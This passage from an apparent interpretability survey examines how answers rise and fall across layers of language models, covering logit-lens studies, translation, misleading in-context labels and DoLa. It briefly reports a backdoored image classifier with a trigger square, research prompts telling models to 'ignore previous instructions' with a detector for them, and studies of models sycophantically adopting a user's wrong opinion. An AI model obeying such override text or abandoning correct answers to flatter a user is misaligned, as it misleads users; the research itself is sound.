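The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey is a further refinement that combines this backward pass with separate averages for eight groups of similar states. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that its designers choose the weight of each group so that the lens shows the intermediate steps of sample problems. Using separate groups might reduce the cancellation between contexts, but the result is still one matrix per layer. Because the weights are chosen to make intermediate steps visible, a plot from this lens may exaggerate how strongly those steps lead.

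### Which reversals survive?

No study has counted reversals on the same prompts with both the logit lens and the J-lens. Their agreement at each depth is the best indication of where the J-lens could make a difference. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found almost no agreement in about the first third of the depth, where neither lens gives meaningful readings. From about 38% to 58%, the J-lens often reveals words that the logit lens does not, so a dip there under the logit lens could well disappear under the J-lens. From about 62% on, their readings converge, and in the last few layers they are nearly the same.

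The J-lens is therefore unlikely to remove a reversal near the end of the network. If the correct answer ranks first at 95% of depth and a wrong one ranks first at the output, both lenses will probably show the switch. In the middle of the network, the J-lens removes some misleading dips but adds other rises and falls. Some of these reflect real steps in the computation, as 21 and 42 did, and others may come from the averaging.

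## What holds the top ranks before the answer arrives?

In the arithmetic problem where the top-ranked number was 21, then 42, then 49, the answer, 49, ranked lower for a while because other useful numbers were ahead of it. Displacement like this could produce a reversal even if the model's support for the answer never weakened. To show that displacement caused a reversal, researchers need to know whether the answer's own score fell and whether the model used the content that ranked above it.

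When a single token overtakes the answer, it affects the answer's probability far more than its rank. Suppose the answer has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.5. If the logit of one intermediate result then rises from a negligible level to 8, with all other logits unchanged, the answer's probability falls to about 0.05, but its rank falls by only one place. For the answer to drop from rank 5 to rank 48, at least 43 tokens would have to overtake it.

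### Frequent words and default options

The common words that the tuned lens ranks highest at Pythia-6.9B's first layer mostly lose that rank to other tokens later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* attributes their early lead to the limited information in the early layers. Attention has had few chances to gather context, and the hidden state hasn't yet reached the middle MLPs that store most factual knowledge. With no information about the text, the safest guess is a common token, since the ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of all tokens in English Wikipedia. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up about 10% of the early top guesses and roughly four times that share of the final predictions.

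The early lead of common words explains late answers better than it explains reversals. If the answer is "Warsaw", common words hold the top ranks in early layers and then drop, so the rank of "Warsaw" improves. A reversal can appear when the answer is a common word, which may lead at the first layer by default and then lose to a more specific word. The study tracked which tokens led and how often the leader changed, so it doesn't show whether the answer's own score fell.

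The depth at which the answer reaches rank 1 depends on the kind of word and on the token's position in the answer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. When Pythia correctly answered factual questions with three-token answers, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. When the model predicts "City", for example, its input already includes "New York". A plot for the first token therefore shows other tokens at rank 1 through many more layers than a plot for the last token does.

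The logit lens doesn't show the frequent-word pattern. Its early top guesses are mostly outside the 1,000 most common tokens, which the study attributes to poor decoding. Tokens outside that group make up nearly the whole vocabulary, so a meaningless guess would usually be one of them.

The frequent words could come from the tuned lens's fixed offset rather than the model's states, and the researchers tested for this bias in two ways. First, they compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average in the model's final output, and found a close match. But a lens that always returned the model's average output, whatever its input, would match perfectly, so this test can't rule out the bias. Second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.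 This is better evidence that the early states favour common words, though a lens that learns to raise "of" and "and" might also raise "the" if their rows in the unembedding are similar. The researchers also argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer. However, training should push the lens toward average output most strongly in the early layers, where the state carries the least information about the next token. The researchers didn't remove the early guesses from the state to see whether the output changed, so there is no causal evidence that the model uses them.

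In multiple-choice questions, the other permitted answers displace the correct one. After the letters reach the top ranks in Pythia, the leading letter keeps changing, with some bias towards "A" in the middle layers. While the four letters hold the top four ranks, none of them can fall by more than three places. On film reviews, "positive" stays ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. These default preferences make an early lead hard to interpret. If "A" is correct and leads at layer 18 but loses to "C" at layer 24, the model may never have identified "A" as correct.

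The patching test described earlier supports the gathering stage, because it showed that later layers use the set of permitted answers in the copied state, but it didn't examine the lean towards "A". Llama 3-8B gathered its options less cleanly. In one film-review example, "neutral" still ranked second at layer 28 even though it wasn't a permitted answer, and on multiple-choice questions a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of a capital. In this model, the tuned lens placed the end of the gathering stage later than patching did.

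### Inputs to a later step

A word can also rank first because the model uses it in the next step of its computation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland after one worked example about Somalia. Under the logit lens, "Poland" ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 19 to the last layer, 23. On a plot, the country's line falls and crosses the capital's rising line. The same pattern appeared when models capitalised a word or put a verb in the past tense, and in models with up to 176 billion parameters. The lines typically crossed about two thirds of the way through the layers.

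These average plots include only questions the models answered correctly. In them, the country's rank reverses and gets worse while the answer's rank improves without reversing.

The switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" comes from the MLP at layer 19, which adds a vector $o$ to the state $h$. Ignoring normalisation, the new score of a token $v$ with unembedding row $w_v$ is

$$w_v \cdot (h + o) = w_v \cdot h + w_v \cdot o.$$

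The first term depends on the country in the state. If $o$ raises capitals in general, one fixed vector can produce the right capital for many countries, as these invented scores show:

| Token | Score before | Change from $o$ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Warsaw | 7 | +5 | 12 |
| Beijing | 3 | +5 | 8 |

"Warsaw" ranks above "Beijing" because a state that favours "Poland" already gives "Warsaw" a higher score. If the state had favoured "China", the same vector would have put "Beijing" first.

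Merullo and colleagues tested this by taking the vector from a single prompt and substituting it for the output of the MLPs at layers 18 to 23 in prompts unrelated to capital cities, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The correct capital then ranked first for 21.3% of countries, and its typical rank (from the mean reciprocal rank) improved from about 10 to about 3. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of these tests. A vector for capitalising words put the right form first 53.5% of the time, and one for past tenses did so 7.8% of the time.

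The country in the prompt determined which capital rose. This is good but limited evidence that the displacing word serves as an input. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalisation but less well for capitals and past tenses, and Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

The X pattern disappeared when the prompt stated the answer. With "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" earlier in the text, "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16 onward and "Poland" never did. Other cases could be checked the same way. If an answer ranks low because an input to the next step ranks above it, stating the answer in the prompt should remove the delay.

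Sometimes the intermediate answer stays ahead of the right answer through the final layer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama-2-7B 568 questions about relatives, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They compared the scores of the right answer, "Leopold", the intermediate answer, "Maria", and Mozart's own spouse, "Constanze". The right answer scored highest on 52.3% of the questions and the intermediate answer on 42.4%.

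Their explanation depends on word order. A position can't use later text, so the state at "mother" is the same as it would be in "Mozart's mother is", and its late layers favour "Maria". On questions the model gets wrong, the last position draws heavily on that state around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to compute Maria's spouse. Those layers raise the score of the right answer, "Leopold", but raise that of "Maria" more. When Yu and colleagues gave lower layers access to the higher-layer states of other positions, accuracy improved in four models, as the explanation predicts, though the added connections could also have helped in other ways.

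*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar exchange in a model that reuses layers and was trained on two-step questions. At the position of the second relation, that relation's own probability begins to fall at layer 6, just as the answer's begins to rise.

### The steps may not come in order

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on longer questions, intermediate results often do not become readable before the answer, as they always would if each step had to finish before the next began. The paper used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a new prompt and has the model describe it. The table shows the average layer at which Llama 3-8B's states first produced each item, on questions the model answered correctly.

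| Steps in the question | First intermediate result, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, the answer became readable before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve likely answers by association and later attention layers select among them. To test whether the early signal matters, they replaced individual states with states from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disrupting the subject did, especially on questions with more steps. In Llama 3-8B, disrupting the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disrupting the subject.

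The early readings call for some caution because Patchscopes runs the copied state through the model again, and the model may compute part of the answer during that second run. Text generated from early states is also noisy, though the order on Llama's four-step questions stayed the same after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspect readings. If an answer appears early by association, intermediate results could later push it down the ranking before it recovers. That would be a real dip, but a table of first appearances can't show it.

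Lu and colleagues directly compared intermediate and final results in Huginn, the model that repeats the same four blocks. They selected 67 arithmetic problems that it answered correctly and whose results were single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They again compared only states from the same block. Both the 6 and the 7 rose quickly in the first few cycles, and the 7 generally ranked higher. If the model calculated step by step, the 6 should have risen first and the 7 later.

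Around the sixth cycle, the answer and the intermediate result swapped ranks in most examples. Lu and colleagues mention that the model might be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they don't treat the swap as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. They had no causal test, and two digits with similar scores can swap ranks after a small change in either score. The swap also doesn't show whether the answer's score fell or the intermediate result's score rose. More cycles barely helped the model on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 cycles to 4.9% with 32. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy reached 24.9%.

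### English before the target language

When Llama-2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English "flower" in the middle layers before the correct "花" replaces it. Wendler and colleagues tracked both words in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, neither word had noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers.

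The Chinese word's average probability never fell from an earlier peak, so the answer didn't reverse. A plot of the top guess would show "flower" replaced by "花", but only a plot of the English word's probability would show a peak and a decline. Individual prompts could behave differently from the average.

English may lead because the model translates the word into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the abstract concept in the middle layers lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because the training text was about 90% English. On that view, the model need not use the English word for anything, and "flower" ranks first because the lens can only output tokens and "flower" is the nearest one.

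The apparent strength of the English lead also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a clustering model to the same states. The clustering model learns what states typically look like for text in each language, then estimates which language a new state most resembles. The logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did, and those mostly favoured the languages of the task.

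Both alternatives are also biased, because the tuned lens learns to anticipate the output and the clustering model learns to recognise the language of the input. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the English lead was false, and Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method is right. Comparing models with a single method is more informative. On translation, the logit lens showed English as a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B, and an even weaker one in Apertus-8B.

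*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses a causal experiment to separate the choice of output language from the content. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 often switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the state at that layer carried a preference for English rather than a translation.

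Content transferred one layer later than English. On reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language but not in another, copying the state from the correct run into the incorrect one gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question gave about 26%, close to chance. When the correct run's target language was not English, the switch to that language mostly began around layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer outputs than the switch to English. It reached 44% for Khmer and Chinese but 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. The same order, with English first, then content, then the final language, appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model.

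Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal at layer 16 as a default towards English, but the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the signal could partly reflect that request. The experiment shows that a signal favouring English at that depth can influence the model's output, but not that "flower" must rank first before the model can produce "花". A more direct test would remove the English word's direction from the middle layers of an ordinary French-to-Chinese run and check whether the model still produced the Chinese word.

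*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), another patching study of translation, found that English as a target language seemed neither to steer the output strongly nor to be easy to steer away from. The researchers tentatively suggest that English is a more neutral carrier of meaning. That fits the concept explanation better than the literal-translation explanation.

### Written words inside speech models

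Some speech models take in and produce short units of sound as tokens, alongside text tokens. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied the logit lens to one such model, built on Llama-3.2-3B. While the model processed speech, speech tokens held most of the probability up to layer 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. The pattern remained when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens, so the larger text vocabulary doesn't explain it.

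Here speech tokens, the kind the model finally produces, do lose their lead and regain it. Thousands of text tokens could outrank a speech token in the middle layers, so its rank could fall much further than that of a Chinese word outranked by a single English one. But speech tokens may lead early only because early states tend to resemble the current input token. The totals also don't show whether the score of the specific speech token the model goes on to produce ever falls.

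The text in the middle layers often matched what the speaker had said, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. For 62% of words, the written form of the word being spoken appeared in the logit lens's top ten at some layer and some point during the word. It sometimes formed gradually, with "Pakistan" first appearing as "pack". Separate linear probes for each layer identified 88% of the words. With both methods, the word was easiest to read in the middle layers and harder near the output. The probes don't use the unembedding, so a change of coordinates towards the output can't fully explain why the word becomes harder to read.

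The next word and the answers to simple factual prompts were also readable. For example, "London" appeared after a spoken question about the capital of the United Kingdom. But Sternberg and colleagues did not find that the model consistently transcribed first and predicted afterwards. Model variants with more readable transcriptions also did better on spoken factual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Better training could improve both, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the transcriptions changed the answers.

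## When do later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one?

In the capital-city and translation examples, the correct answer replaces an intermediate word that leads in the middle layers. A wrong answer can also replace a correct one that leads in those layers. Researchers call this overthinking, a term from work on image classifiers.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used the term "overthinking" for any network whose earlier layers are already enough for a correct prediction. The remaining layers then waste computation, and if they change the answer, they make it wrong. To read the earlier layers, the researchers attached six small classifiers at intervals through image-classification networks. They trained these classifiers to predict the correct category without changing the networks' own weights.

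VGG-16, one of the networks, classified 59% of test pictures correctly in a task with 200 categories. For 75% of the pictures, at least one of its seven predictions (six internal and one final) was right. So for 16% of the pictures, or about two in five of the network's errors, an internal classifier was right but the final prediction was wrong. In other tests, this share of the errors reached about half. In one such case, the first internal classifier labelled a picture of a banana correctly, but the full network labelled it ice cream. Kaya and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to the overall shape, while later layers pick up finer details that can point to the wrong category.

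These counts overstate the harm, because seven classifiers that make different mistakes will together be right on more pictures than any one of them, even if the later ones are no worse. VGG-16's best internal classifier was 59.3% accurate, barely above the full network's 58.6%. In the other three networks, no internal classifier beat the final prediction, so the later layers corrected more answers than they spoiled. The correct predictions that later layers changed also had low confidence, about 0.3 on average compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. Stopping VGG-16 at the first sufficiently confident prediction raised its accuracy to 60.4% at best.

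A clearer case comes from a sabotaged network, trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. Different mistakes by equally good classifiers can't explain a fall that large. The square, a misleading feature of the input, changed the answer late in the network.

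### Wrong labels in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by putting wrong examples in the prompt. They tested 11 models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four sizes of Pythia, Llama-2-7B, and versions of the first three trained to follow instructions. They used 14 text-classification datasets, covering areas such as sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and news topics. In a toy dataset, the task was to name an object's category.

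Each prompt gave up to 40 worked examples and then a new item to classify. In one condition all the labels were correct, and in another the researchers swapped labels between classes, so that every item in a class carried the same wrong label. On the toy task, a prompt might label vegetables "sport", sports "animal" and animals "plant/vegetable", and then ask about a beet. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, and used the logit lens to measure calibrated accuracy after every layer.

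With 40 examples, swapping the labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the swapped label about twice as often, relative to chance, as it did without examples, so it was copying the swap and not just guessing.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were true or swapped. It then rose with true labels and fell with swapped ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap opened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it opened between layers 13 and 17.

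The late fall in accuracy appears on more datasets in some models than in others. The researchers picked one middle layer per model and compared it with the last layer on 16 datasets, including a second toy task. With swapped labels, the middle layer was more accurate on all 16 for Llama-2-7B and on 15 for GPT-J, but on only 11 or 12 for six of the 11 models. If the two layers were equally good, the middle one would still win on at least 11 datasets about one time in ten by chance, and more often if it was chosen because it did well. The evidence is therefore weak for any one of those six models, although the middle layer was more accurate on most datasets in all 11.

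It is also debatable whether the final answer is a mistake. If every vegetable in the prompt carries the label "sport", then "sport" is the correct continuation of the pattern for "beet". A model that calls it a vegetable is right about beets but wrong about the text. Two further tests bear on this:

- **Inconsistent labels.** The researchers also used random labels, and prompts in which half the labels were true. Neither gives the model a consistent rule to follow, yet accuracy still fell in the late layers.
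- **Meaningless labels.** They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews. Accuracy with wrong labels again fell late, but the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The middle layers' advantage therefore depends on what the label words ordinarily mean.

### What happens without the late layers

To find which components cause the fall in accuracy, Halawi and colleagues removed either all of the late layers, only their attention, or only their MLPs. The late layers were those after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure.

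| Model | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | swapped | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | swapped | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | swapped | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-J | true | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | true | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | true | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

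The evidence is strong only for GPT-J. Its accuracy with swapped labels rose by 10.3 points when the late layers were removed, and by almost as much when only their attention was removed. Removing the late MLPs made little difference. We would expect this if the late layers copy the wrong labels, because only attention can bring in information from earlier positions.

The other two models gained much less. If the errors in two figures are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points without its late layers is only 1.3 standard errors. Its gain of 4.1 points without late attention is close to two. GPT-NeoX gained 0.9 points without its late layers, which could easily be chance, and lost a little without late attention. Cutting GPT-NeoX at a different layer might show a larger gain. It was more accurate at layer 27 than at its last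 layer on 14 of the 16 datasets, but that count doesn't include the size of the differences.

Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the effect. The gap between true and swapped labels was 28.1 points in the full model and 16.3 points without the layers after layer 16, so the wrong labels had already affected the prediction by that layer.

When the examples in the prompt have true labels, accuracy mostly rises with depth, and the late layers do little harm. Removing them lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 1.5 points and changed that of the other two models by about half a point. The same layers that lower GPT-J's accuracy by 10 points after wrong examples raise it slightly after correct ones, so this reversal depends on the prompt. In Halawi and colleagues' table, removing GPT2-XL's late layers slightly lowers its accuracy with true labels, although they write that it helps.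 They also report that stopping at the critical layer helped on a majority of datasets with true labels, so the late layers may do harm on some tasks.

### Heads that copy the wrong label

Attention in each layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier position and copies information from the positions with high weights. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came next. Halawi and colleagues suspected that similar heads in the late layers were copying the wrong labels, and called them false induction heads.

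They looked for heads that, when the model has to label a beet, attend to the labels that followed tomato, garlic and kale. For a head $h$, the score was

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the weight that the head gives to the label of example $i$ when the new item is $x$, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its weight on labels from the same class and 0.2 on the others scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on each class scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer.

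The researchers used only the toy dataset to pick the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the model's heads. They then set these heads' outputs to zero on the 14 real datasets. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and swapped labels and lowered accuracy with true labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The toy task involves vegetables and sports, while the real datasets include film reviews and news topics, so heads that affect both must do something fairly general.

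The effect varied widely between datasets. Removing the five heads closed about 11% of the gap on one hate-speech dataset but 95% on RTE, an inference dataset. Removing them also closed less of the gap when the labels were random (31%) or half true (15%). When each head's output was decoded with the logit lens, the five heads raised the swapped label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's, while random heads showed almost no difference. The wrong label's lead therefore comes at least partly from heads that promote it.

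Most of the gap remained without these heads. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the components responsible, or that setting a head to zero disturbs the model in other ways, because the head's normal output may be far from zero. Later work supports the first suggestion. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples add one to every correct sum, and found two further groups of heads that help process false examples. A model succeeds at that task only by following the examples instead of ordinary arithmetic, so heads that carry over a pattern from the prompt are harmful only when the pattern is unwanted.

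### Does the late fall appear with other lenses and models?

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens, which let them include models on which the logit lens works poorly. In BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, calibrated accuracy on the inference dataset SICK when the prompt contained wrong examples peaked at 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. These peaks are not far above chance, which is about 0.33 because SICK has three labels. They found a similar peak for most models and tasks, so the late fall doesn't depend on using the logit lens.

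Direct commands in the prompt may have a similar effect. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to the prompts to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE". With these prompts, GPT-NeoX was more accurate at layer 20 than at its last layer. Belrose and colleagues told Pythia 12B to print a particular wrong answer, which lowered its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions from 67% to zero. On five of nine tasks, a detector identified these prompts almost perfectly from the unusual way the answers' probabilities changed across the layers. But it didn't check whether the right answer had led at an earlier layer, so these changes may not have been reversals.

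In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on somewhat newer models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on versions of both with extra training to make their middle layers more readable. When the prompt contained wrong examples, accuracy peaked at a middle layer and then fell on all eight of their classification tasks.

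Wrong information in an ordinary passage also misleads newer models. *LLM Microscope* gave six models trivia questions along with a passage in which a wrong answer replaced the right one. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly without a passage and 36% with the altered one. This compares two prompts, not two layers, so it doesn't show that the model ever had the right answer while processing the altered passage.

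### A wrong opinion can act before the answer forms

The difference between prompts and layers matters most when a user states a wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to each multiple-choice question. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, because the models couldn't answer all the questions on their own.

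In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues tracked each option's logit, scaled so that the lowest of the four options scored 0 and the highest 1. The scores with and without the user's opinion were similar in layers 1 to 10 and separated around layers 16 to 19. Without the opinion, the correct option then pulled ahead, but with it, the user's option pulled ahead and the correct one never gained a strong lead. The plots therefore show a correct answer that failed to form, so its rank might not reverse across layers, although the researchers describe the effect as an override of learned knowledge.

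Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when the prompt included the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed all four options near 25% through layer 16. After that, the correct option rose on prompts without the opinion, while the user's option rose on prompts with it.

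Since the lens might have missed an earlier answer, they also used patching. They copied the state at the last token from the plain run into a run that produced a different letter, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output moved back:

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the plain run's letter minus the logit of the other run's letter, and "target" is the run that receives the copied state. A value of 0 means the copied state changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's letter.

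In one comparison, the other run contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, so that a different letter was correct. Copying the state had almost no effect before layer 17, so the last position held no usable choice of letter until then. When the other run contained the user's opinion, copying began to help at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reached the last position several layers before the model selected an answer there, and it biased the selection. A few early attention heads carried the opinion, and removing them greatly reduced agreement with the user while barely changing accuracy on plain prompts. Mistral and Gemma models showed the same order, with the opinion spread over more heads.

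This evidence concerns the last position. The model might have singled out the correct option earlier at the position of that option's own text.

When a user only asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered correctly, just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when a user stated an opinion. Probes showed that several of the others strongly encoded the original correct answer, and restoring their earlier output moved the model back towards it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. But the probes show only that the heads carry information about that answer, so measuring whether their output lowers its logit would be a more direct test.

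Apparent agreement among several speakers can be more persuasive than one user's claim. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested a 32-layer model on 400 questions. The model gave way on 44% of them when a user asserted a wrong answer, and on 98% or more when a jury's verdict appeared as tool output. At the last layer, a linear probe trained on prompts without pressure was less than 1% accurate under the tool jury, where guessing would give 25%, so the state consistently pointed to a wrong option. With the logit lens, the effect of a jury first appeared at layers 14 to 17, close to where the Llama model in the other two studies selected its answer. This timing again fits a biased selection better than a late change of answer.

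### Do late layers do harm in general?

The results from misleading prompts could suggest that late layers tend to spoil good answers. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found the opposite in 17 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Deng used 278 pairs of short contexts that differed only in a detail such as a negation, so that the correct answer changed from one candidate word to the other. At each layer, Deng subtracted one candidate's logit from the other's and compared this margin between the two contexts:

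$$\mathrm{DiD}(\ell) = \mathrm{margin}_a(\ell) - \mathrm{margin}_b(\ell).$$

If "safe" leads "dangerous" by 2 in both contexts, the measure is 0, so a general preference for one word cancels out. In the middle layers, the measure often favoured the wrong answers, but the late layers corrected this, and the models got at least 97% of the pairs right.

Deng tested whether the late layers were responsible by removing everything that the last 15% of layers add in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but the changes were concentrated where the middle layers had leaned most towards the wrong answer. Among the third of pairs with the strongest lean, 11% of answers changed, compared with none among the third with the weakest. On a second task, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

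The measured lean toward the wrong answer depends on the method. In a Llama model, it was 0.72 with the logit lens but 0.023 when Deng copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and observed which word the model produced. The removal experiment is better evidence because it compares real outputs. It shows that some correct answers depend on the late layers, just as some wrong answers do in GPT-J.

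The decoding method DoLa also assumes that late layers help. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that predictions of names and dates keep changing in the last layers of LLaMA, the first generation of Llama models, while predictions of words like "the" settle earlier. They took the late changes to be factual knowledge entering the prediction, and amplified them by dividing each token's final probability by its probability at an earlier layer:

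$$\hat p(v) \propto \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}.$$

Here $q_N$ is the final distribution and $q_M$ is the candidate-layer distribution that differs most from it. The method excludes tokens whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratios are 1 and 4, so DoLa chooses "Olympia" with a probability of 0.8, although the model's top guess was "Seattle". But if the late layers lower "Olympia" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise "Seattle" from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.5, and DoLa makes the error worse. DoLa should therefore help broadly if late layers tend to add facts, and hurt broadly if they tend to make correct answers less likely.

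Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. Part of this gain came from fewer refusals to answer. In the 33-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, but the share of true answers also fell, from 62.5% to 56.4%.

Most other models did not show the same gains. Da Silva and colleagues, who found the scoring error described earlier, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table shows the share of probability each model assigned to true answers on TruthfulQA. The researchers searched for the settings that worked best for each model on a related measure.

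| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia gained much, both Qwen models lost, and the other six hardly changed. On a second test of factual accuracy, Llama 1 gained five points, Pythia lost three, and the rest moved by at most one. So in most of these models, the late layers don't shift probability towards or away from true answers in a way that DoLa can use. One likely reason is that right and wrong answers become probable at the same layer, so the earlier distribution contains little useful information.

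Early exit, which stops the computation at a middle layer, is a more direct test, because it would improve accuracy on most prompts if late layers usually did harm. Wynn and colleagues stopped each model at the first layer where the probability of its leading label passed a threshold. When the examples in the prompt were wrong, this was more accurate than running the full model on most datasets, over a broad range of thresholds. When the examples were correct, stopping too early lost some of their benefit. On some datasets, one threshold avoided most of the harm and kept nearly all of the benefit, but on others, avoiding more of the harm meant losing more of the benefit.

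They also had to rule out exits in the first half of the network, where the models were often confident in wrong answers. If no layer is confident enough, their complete system answers the question without the examples. Skipping the late layers is therefore only part of the reason it limits the damage from bad prompts.

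## Which components lower a token's score, and what are they for?

The false induction heads in GPT-J promote a wrong label. Other components write vectors that lower the score of particular tokens, sometimes including the right answer. Researchers have found single neurons, attention heads and whole MLP layers that do this. Many of them are near the end of the network, so they are plausible causes when an answer ranks first in a middle layer and then falls.

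### Measuring a component's effect on one token

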